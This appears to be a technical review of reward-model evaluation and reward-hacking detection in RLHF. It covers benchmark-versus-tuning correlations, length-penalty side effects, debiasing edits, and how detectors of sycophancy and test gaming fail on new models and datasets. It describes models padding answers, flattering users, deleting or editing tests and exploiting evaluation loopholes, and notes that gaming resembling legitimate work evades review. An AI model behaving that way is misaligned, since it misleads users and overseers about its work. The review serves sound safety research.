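Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer a higher score. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but errors that give bad answers the highest scores do the most damage, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor the highest-scoring answers.

In an invented example, a scorer rates answers by their true quality but adds a huge bonus to any answer that ends "This has been fully verified." This ending tells the reader nothing, and the model adds it at random to 5% of its answers. Exactly one answer in a random pair has the ending 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the time. In those pairs, the scorer always picks the answer with the ending and is wrong half the time, so its overall accuracy is about 95%, and every error favours the ending.

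With n = 64, the chance that at least one answer has the ending is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. On average about three of the 64 have it, and the scorer picks the best of those three, however good the other 61 are. The table gives the quality of the selected answer in standard deviations above the model's average, assuming quality is normally distributed. The last row is for a scorer with the same accuracy whose errors are random.

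| | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected answer has the ending | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| Quality, when all errors favour the ending | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Quality, when errors are random | 1.02 | 1.75 | 2.32 |

At n = 64, the biased scorer does no better than a perfect scorer choosing among three answers. A scorer with random errors could match it while being right on only 62% of pairs.

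A benchmark can miss such a flaw if few of its pairs test for it. Zhang and colleagues found that in every category of the RewardBench test set, fewer than 1.5% of the pairs have bold type in only one answer. A reward model could prefer bold type every time and lose almost no accuracy on RewardBench.

### How well benchmark scores predict tuning results

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of language models tuned using them. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, changing only the reward model, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the resulting models. The best tuned model would win about 55% of comparisons with the starting model, and four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error.

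Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 Arena votes was the best predictor of these results, and the highest overall correlation Frick and colleagues report is 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but they had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores can weaken or even reverse a correlation. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures, so the highest correlation is probably an overestimate.

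Both the predictor and the outcome are based on Arena votes. If voters like heavy formatting, a reward model that also favors it will do well on the accuracy test and produce a model that they vote for. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the results for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, but the correlations with tests of factual and mathematical correctness didn't change. The 0.77 correlation is therefore evidence that accuracy predicts popularity, but it doesn't show whether accuracy predicts gaming.

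They also found that a reward model's scores on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the results better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that the language model can exploit any weak area during training. A developer comparing two reward models should therefore look at the worst category as well as the average.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward after reinforcement learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues tuned four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, the confidence interval around 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, which overlaps with the interval for Frick's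 result. The two studies also used different tuning methods and different standards of truth, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

Other evidence also suggests that the pairing of reward model and language model matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a RewardBench 2 finding that high benchmark scores can fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the tuned model come from different lineages. It also cites a study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks, so choosing better test pairs may restore some of the link between benchmark scores and those results.

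### Which errors tuning acts on

Shang and colleagues also explain why accuracy can be a poor guide. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the direct push that training gives an answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

If the model writes a padded answer 20% of the time and it scores 0.3 above average, training pushes the model toward it with a strength of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. An answer with an invented quotation might score 1.5 above average, but if the model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, the push is 0.0015, which is 40 times weaker. An error on a rare answer therefore has little effect at first. Because training moves the model away from answers that score below average, an error that still leaves an answer below average also does little harm, unless that answer was the best one.

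Some scorer errors even help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, a model trained on the true rewards settled on it for a long time. A model trained with a scorer that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 went straight to the best one.

The formula also helps explain a 2025 result by Razin and colleagues, on which this work builds. They showed that training with an accurate reward model can work poorly if its scores vary too little. A reward model that gives three answers 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 may rank them perfectly, but no score is more than 0.01 from the average, so each training step changes the tuned model very little.

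The theory assumes a single prompt and a model much simpler than a neural network. To test it on real models, Shang and colleagues changed the accuracy measure to ignore an error when all the worse answers score below the model's average. This change usually made the measure better at predicting the results. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not help consistently, so the part of the theory about those answers has less practical support.

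Zhang's results also show that a rare feature may not stay rare. The starting model used bold type in only 0.4% of its answers, but with five answers to each of 20,000 prompts, the first round of DPO would still have about 400 examples.

### When correcting one bias brings out another

If a test finds that a reward model favours long answers, the obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can leave the tuned model worse in other ways, an effect that they call *reward bias substitution*. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against a Skywork reward model, and changed the reward to

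reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran four trials for each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. The table compares no penalty with the strongest.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

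Neither accuracy on a multiple-choice exam nor the rate at which the model gave in to users changed by a statistically significant amount. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who re-tested only length would have counted the correction as a success, and adding the multiple-choice exam would not have revealed the problem.

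Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the model switching from one source of reward to another. A simpler possible explanation is that the length penalty removes hedges and reasoning directly because they take up tokens, even if the reward model doesn't score confident answers higher. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either way the developer needs to measure more than length.

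The replacement is hard to predict from correlations alone. A length penalty did not detectably increase sycophancy in the GRPO runs, even though a correlation between sycophancy and shorter answers suggested that it might. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt.

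#### Why a fixed test set can't confirm a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting language model. The correction succeeds with one model and does harm with another, although the test results are identical. The test answers need not resemble what either model writes after tuning.

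When Lamparth and colleagues applied a published method for removing length bias to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. This figure pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on school maths problems dropped by 3.6 points after the correction.

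Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated them. Twelve others reported better tuned models but did not check enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the tuned model's quality.

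They advise doing best-of-n sampling or a short tuning run with the reward model before and after the correction, then comparing true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. They recommend repeating this with at least two starting models from different lineages. Even then, a developer can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

### Correcting several biases together

If fixing one bias brings out another, a developer might try to fix several at once. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do this in *BIASREDUCER* by editing only the reward model's last layer, which turns an internal vector into a score. From preference pairs and controlled rewrites, they learn a direction in that vector's space for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They then reduce the last layer's dependence on each direction by an amount that only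 slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary preference data. For a new dataset, the program selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without data on which answers people preferred.

They tested five reward models on three sets of pairs designed to expose biases.

| Test | Original accuracy | One attribute edited | Several attributes edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
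| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the first edit. On Arena-StyleConflict, where style and preference conflict, editing raised accuracy only to chance. The edited reward models' scores largely stopped depending on style, but on average they still didn't identify the better answer.

Liu and colleagues then tuned two language models with GRPO against RM-Mistral-7B, with and without the edits. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers.

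| | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before tuning | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Tuned, original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Tuned, edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before tuning | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Tuned, original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Tuned, edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

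The rows for the original reward model also give an independent check on whether tests of a scorer predict the tuned model's behaviour. He and colleagues had searched RM-Mistral-7B for biases and found that it rewards padding. Tuning against it made both language models more verbose, though Llama only slightly.

The edits reduced verbosity and sycophancy without lowering quality, so neither of these biases replaced the other. But the main results don't include confidence or factual accuracy after tuning, the measures that got worse under Lamparth's length penalty. They also don't include a model tuned with only one attribute edited, so it is unclear whether editing several attributes together prevents substitution better than editing one.

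### Which flaws are likely to be exploited

A flaw's effect on the tuned model seems to depend mostly on how readily the model produces the rewarded feature, how much reward the feature brings, and how many prompts allow it. This is an inference from the theory and results above, since no experiment described here varies all three separately.

If a feature adds a bonus b and has no connection with the rest of the score, the exact solution behind DPO gives

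odds of the feature after tuning = odds before × e^(b/β)

With β = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Bonus | Answers with the feature before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 13% |

Cutting the bonus to a fifth has about the same effect as making the feature 50 times rarer. The size of the bonus should therefore matter more than the feature's starting frequency in a long training run, but less in a short one, because the model has to produce the feature before training can reinforce it.

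Some direct evidence suggests that how often a model produces a feature before training only partly predicts whether it will learn that feature. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, with half a point for each. When the model already followed one much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one. In other cases with the same kind of gap, it learned both quickly.

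A shortcut can appear only in answers to prompts that leave room for it. If one prompt in ten leaves room for an invented quotation, at most 10% of answers can contain one, however large the scorer's bonus. The harm on those prompts could still be serious. The bonus may vary by topic, as it did for triple spaces, so the developer should estimate it separately for each kind of prompt.

A best-of-n trial tests all three properties together without any training. The developer samples 64 answers to each of 300 prompts, keeps the highest-scoring answer to each, and compares how often the feature appears in the kept answers and in the full set. If it is clearly more common in the kept answers, tuning will probably amplify it. Finding no increase is weaker evidence that tuning won't. If the model produces the feature once in 10,000 answers, the trial's 19,200 samples will contain only about two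 examples, and repeated rounds of tuning could still make it common.

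## Do detectors work on gaming they were not built for?

Developers usually build detectors from known cases of gaming, but the next tuning run may produce another kind, in another model or on other prompts. If a detector catches only cases similar to those it was built from, a low number of flags is only weak evidence that the new model isn't gaming the preference signal.

Published results on this conflict. When Akter and colleagues moved their Evaluator Stress Test from one LLM judge to another, F1 fell by about two points, and they conclude that the method captures a stable signal of gaming. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors across datasets from different research groups and found much larger drops. Much of the conflict comes from how much the new cases in each study differed from the old ones.

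### One test across many datasets

RH-Detect converts eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows, into one format. It sorts the behaviour into six categories: gaming the style of an answer, sycophancy, passing a check without solving the task, interfering with the test environment, rewriting the code that computes the reward, and deception. The main experiment uses only 5,021 prompts with free-form responses, from the six datasets that were ready in time. Slightly more than half of the responses show gaming.

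Six language models served as detectors without extra training. Each read the prompt and the response and gave a probability that the response was gaming. A probability of 50% or more counted as a flag. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before it had processed all six datasets.

| Detector | AUROC, all responses pooled | AUROC, average over datasets | False-positive rate | Accuracy, two tool-use datasets | Accuracy, other four |
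|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The best figures are impressive for models that cost less than $5 each to test. But the four strongest detectors in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, which contain long records of agents using tools. They mostly failed by missing cases, and their recall fell by about 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that these two datasets also differ from the rest in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. GPT-5 Nano did better on the two datasets, but it flagged more than a third of all clean responses.

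#### What the 0.962 leaves out

None of the 5,021 responses tests for sycophancy. RH-Detect covers sycophancy only in its multiple-choice track, where the "response" is a selected option, and the six detectors did not run on that track. Quan and colleagues tried a smaller untrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, on it. Its AUROC over all the behaviours in the track was 0.587, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

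Style gaming has more examples, up to 2,261 responses, but its only subcategory is padding, with none for heavy formatting or false confidence. Many of these examples are also easier to recognise than padding in ordinary use, because they come from School of Reward Hacks, whose prompts include the scoring criteria. In one, a recommendation letter is scored partly on how many positive words it contains, and the response uses many superlatives. A detector that reads the prompt can use the criteria to work out which trick to look for, but ordinary users' prompts don't include this information.

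So the benchmark is good evidence about cheating on tests and explicit metrics. It is thin evidence about the commonest forms of preference-signal gaming.

#### Training with one dataset held out

Quan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B as a detector on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset.

| Held-out dataset | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Change |
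|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles) | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski (computing tasks) | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Training helped on five of six, but the average gain depends entirely on Jozdien. The other five changed by about −0.005 on average. The gain on Matonski is well within the noise for 100 responses, and accuracy there fell from 93% to 83% at the fixed threshold. Training also made the detector much more confident in some of its mistakes.

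Similar subject matter didn't guarantee success either. School of Reward Hacks and Jozdien both consist largely of short language and coding tasks. The detector improved greatly when School of Reward Hacks was in the training data and Jozdien was held out, but it got worse when the two were swapped.

A developer who tests a detector on a random split of one collection would not see this failure. When the training and test sets both drew on all six datasets but shared no prompts, the detector's AUROC was 0.997. The same detector scored 0.445 on the multiple-choice track, and one trained on multiple choice scored 0.999 on its own track but 0.492 on free-form responses. Each detector had apparently learned how its own training examples looked and little about gaming.

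### How new were the new cases?

Akter and colleagues found that a detector calibrated on GPT-4's scores had an F1 of 0.713 on a Llama judge's scores, compared with 0.734 under the conditions it was calibrated for. A detector calibrated on the Llama judge's scores had an F1 of 0.718 on GPT-4's. Moving detectors between the study's four tasks gave F1 scores of 0.709 to 0.728, and models from the Mistral and Qwen families gave results close to Llama's without recalibration. On three kinds of edit not used in calibration, such as reordering sentences, F1 fell to 0.709.

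These tests changed the judge, the task, the model or the edits, but kept the same research team, labelling procedure and main kind of gaming. With only about 200 gaming cases, a two-point difference is within the margin of error, so the result rules out a collapse in detector performance but not a moderate drop.

The edit test failed when the kind of gaming changed, as its low recall on flattery showed. The full combination of detectors still caught 71% of sycophantic agreement, because the correlation alarm, which relies on human judgements, caught 67% on its own.

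Beigi and colleagues trained their Auditor, the classifier that reads a reward model's internal vectors, on one kind of gaming and tested it on another. Between sycophancy and length, in either direction, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77, only slightly lower than the 0.8 or so it reached when trained and tested on the same problem. Pairing gaming of coding tests with either of the other two gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

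Recognising the style of the model that wrote the exploits could explain some of this transfer, but it should have helped with code too, and it didn't help much. Tuning gives more persuasive evidence of transfer. When an Auditor trained only on length bias adjusted the rewards, the tuned model's sycophancy rate was 42.1%, compared with 72.4% without the adjustment. These rates come from a separate test of the model's behaviour, not from the Auditor's own scores.

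#### Sycophancy in unfamiliar models

Models may represent even two kinds of sycophancy differently. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes of a model's internal vectors on agreement about facts and agreement about opinions. Applying a probe trained on one kind to the other lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07 in a Gemma model and by 0.22 to 0.30 in a Llama model. Training on both kinds recovered the lost performance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements worked on one another's statements but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Transfer was better in base models, before chat training, so the tuning that a developer wants to check may make a general lie detector less useful.

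In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector works on unfamiliar models. They asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, repeating each question 30 times, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way at least 80% of the time. They then started new conversations in which the user stated the opposite preference. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model reversed its verdict.

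The detectors received only the response, without the user's message. A classifier trained and tested on the same family of models had an average AUROC of 0.667. On other families, the average fell to 0.595, a loss of more than two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Two language models not trained as detectors averaged 0.590 and 0.536. Training on several families together gave 0.85 or more on an unseen open family, but those runs used a different protocol from the one that produced the 0.667, so the broader training may not be the only cause of the gain.

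This seems to contradict Akter's finding that the tuned model's family hardly matters, but the detectors work differently. The edit test measures how the judge's score changes when the format changes, which depends little on the habits of the model that wrote the text. A text classifier can learn to rely on those habits and then fail on a model that lacks them. A developer can also ask the model the neutral question, an option that was not available to Jiang's detectors. That procedure, which produced the labels, is a paired behavioural test and needs no trained detector.

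| Source | What changed | Familiar cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akter and colleagues | Judge | F1 0.734 | F1 0.713–0.718 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Sycophancy to length, or the reverse | AUROC 0.79–0.82 | AUROC 0.75–0.77 |
| Beigi and colleagues | To or from coding tests | AUROC 0.79–0.84 | AUROC 0.55–0.62 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Family of the model | AUROC 0.667 | AUROC 0.595 |
| Quan and colleagues | Free-form to multiple choice, or the reverse | AUROC 0.997–0.999 | AUROC 0.445–0.492 |

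Readers therefore need to check what each paper means by "out-of-distribution". *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses the term for new scenarios about culture, non-US policy and offices, all of which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from a prompt. Changing the subject is a reasonable first test, but it is a much smaller change than switching to a new model that has learned its own way to get high scores from a reward model.

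### How many flags are correct when gaming is rare

Even a detector that carries over perfectly can produce mostly false alarms. Akter and colleagues report a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%, on a test set in which 17% of the outputs were gaming. The share of correct flags is

precision = recall × g / (recall × g + false-positive rate × (1 − g))

where g is the share of outputs that are gaming. For 10,000 outputs:

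| Share that is gaming | Gaming outputs flagged | Clean outputs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1,336 | 515 | 72% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 619 | 1% |

For half the flags to be correct at a gaming rate of 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest false-positive rate in RH-Detect, at 2.2%, and a calculated recall of about 89%. About 98% of its flags were correct on that test set, where half the examples involve gaming, but only about 29% would be correct at a gaming rate of 1%.

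The developer rarely knows g in advance, and it varies widely. In Jiang's sycophancy tests, models switched sides in 5% to 56% of responses, and the average across models ranged from 7% on environmental topics to 39% on education. The test conversations were designed to elicit sycophancy, so the rates could be far lower in ordinary use.

#### Single outputs or whole checkpoints

At a gaming rate of 1%, a developer shouldn't block a release because of individual flags, because even a model that never games would get about 62 flags in 1,000 outputs. The flags are still useful for choosing which outputs people review. A reviewer would find one real case in every nine flagged outputs, compared with one in every hundred chosen at random.

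A detector can be less accurate when it is used to compare whole checkpoints, because false alarms largely cancel if they are equally common in both. Suppose tuning raises the gaming rate from 1% to 5%. The share of flagged outputs then rises from 6.9% to 9.8%. Detecting that rise with the usual 80% power takes about 1,400 outputs per checkpoint, and a program can score them all without human labels. Detecting a rise from zero to 1% would take about 18,000 outputs per checkpoint.

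The weakness is the assumption that the false-positive rate stays the same. If tuning makes good answers longer, and the detector wrongly flags some of them as padding, its false-positive rate might rise from 6.2% to 9.2%. The share of answers flagged would then rise by about three points without any new gaming, almost exactly as in the example. The transfer problem therefore also affects a developer who never changes the task or the judge, because tuning changes the outputs.

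Reading 100 flagged outputs from the tuned model would distinguish the two cases. About 40 of the flags should be correct if gaming has risen to 5%, compared with about eight if only false alarms have increased.

### Gaming on request and gaming unprompted

At least 85% of the responses in RH-Detect's main experiment come from datasets whose makers deliberately prompted for the behaviour. Like the induced gaming used to train detectors on model internals, these cases may be easier to detect than gaming that arises in ordinary tuning.

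*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a reason to separate gaming that follows a hint in the prompt from gaming that occurs without one. Researchers trained two Qwen models on puzzles with a loophole, adding a line to the prompt that hinted at passing the test. The models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of cases, but the gaming almost disappeared when the line was removed at test time. Examples collected with the hint would therefore have been a poor guide to how the same models behaved without it.

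No experiment described here trains a detector on requested flattery and tests it on flattery that arose in ordinary tuning. Jiang's data come closest to the second kind because nobody told the models to agree. Detection was far worse on these data than on RH-Detect, but the comparison is unfair because the detectors tested on Jiang's data couldn't see the user's message. The instructions also forbade the models to open by mentioning or praising the user's preference, which removed the most obvious signs.

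Gaming is also harder to spot in some tasks than in others. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), agents that had permission to exploit their evaluations produced 505 confirmed hacks. A review of their records missed only 33, concentrated in tasks where the finished work looked much like legitimate modelling. It missed none in tasks where an exploit had to leave a visible trace. Flattery and false confidence usually resemble legitimate answers, so recall measured on hacks that leave a trace, such as edited test files, probably overstates how well a detector would catch them.

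### What a better test set would contain

METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation, built the MALT dataset because it had no reliable labels for checking its own monitors. MALT combines prompted and unprompted cases with runs that reviewers confirmed as benign. A dataset for preference signals could follow the same design, with separate results for prompted and unprompted cases and for padding, formatting, flattery and false confidence.

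The clean answers should include some that look like gaming. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the clean examples for sycophancy are honest agreement with a user who is right. A probe that only detects agreement will misclassify these. The equivalents for other faults would be long answers to questions that need them and firm answers to questions with a known date.

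The labels should describe what the model did, whether or not it raised the score. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using 173,561 records of a model writing code. An attempt to cheat by deleting a test can fail if another test still catches the bug. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating recognised successful cheating well, but their AUROC for all attempts was between 0.133 and 0.650. The lowest-scoring detector rated attempts as less suspicious than honest work. Training on attempts raised the range to 0.962–0.998. For preference signals, the examples of gaming should therefore include flattering answers that the reward model scored poorly, because another reward model may score them highly.

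HACKTRACE also compares honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, and tests only on problems absent from training. This stops a detector from succeeding by learning which problems invite cheating. A preference test set should likewise compare honest and gaming responses to the same prompt, and should hold out prompts, whole model families and whole sources from training.

Measuring a detector's false-alarm rate precisely requires many clean answers. If a detector raises four false alarms on 500 clean answers, its measured rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. If the detector catches 78.6% of gamed answers and 1% of all answers are gamed, the share of its flags that are correct could then be anywhere from 28% to 78%. With 80 false alarms on 10,000 clean answers, that range narrows to about 45–56%.

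Cases of unprompted gaming take the most work to collect. If 1% of answers are gamed, finding 200 cases means reading about 20,000 random answers. Reading only the answers that an existing detector flags would cut this to about 1,800, but the set would then contain no cases that the detector misses, so the detector's measured recall would be 100%. The developer can avoid this by also having people label a random sample of the unflagged answers and weighting each case they find there by the number of unflagged answers it represents.
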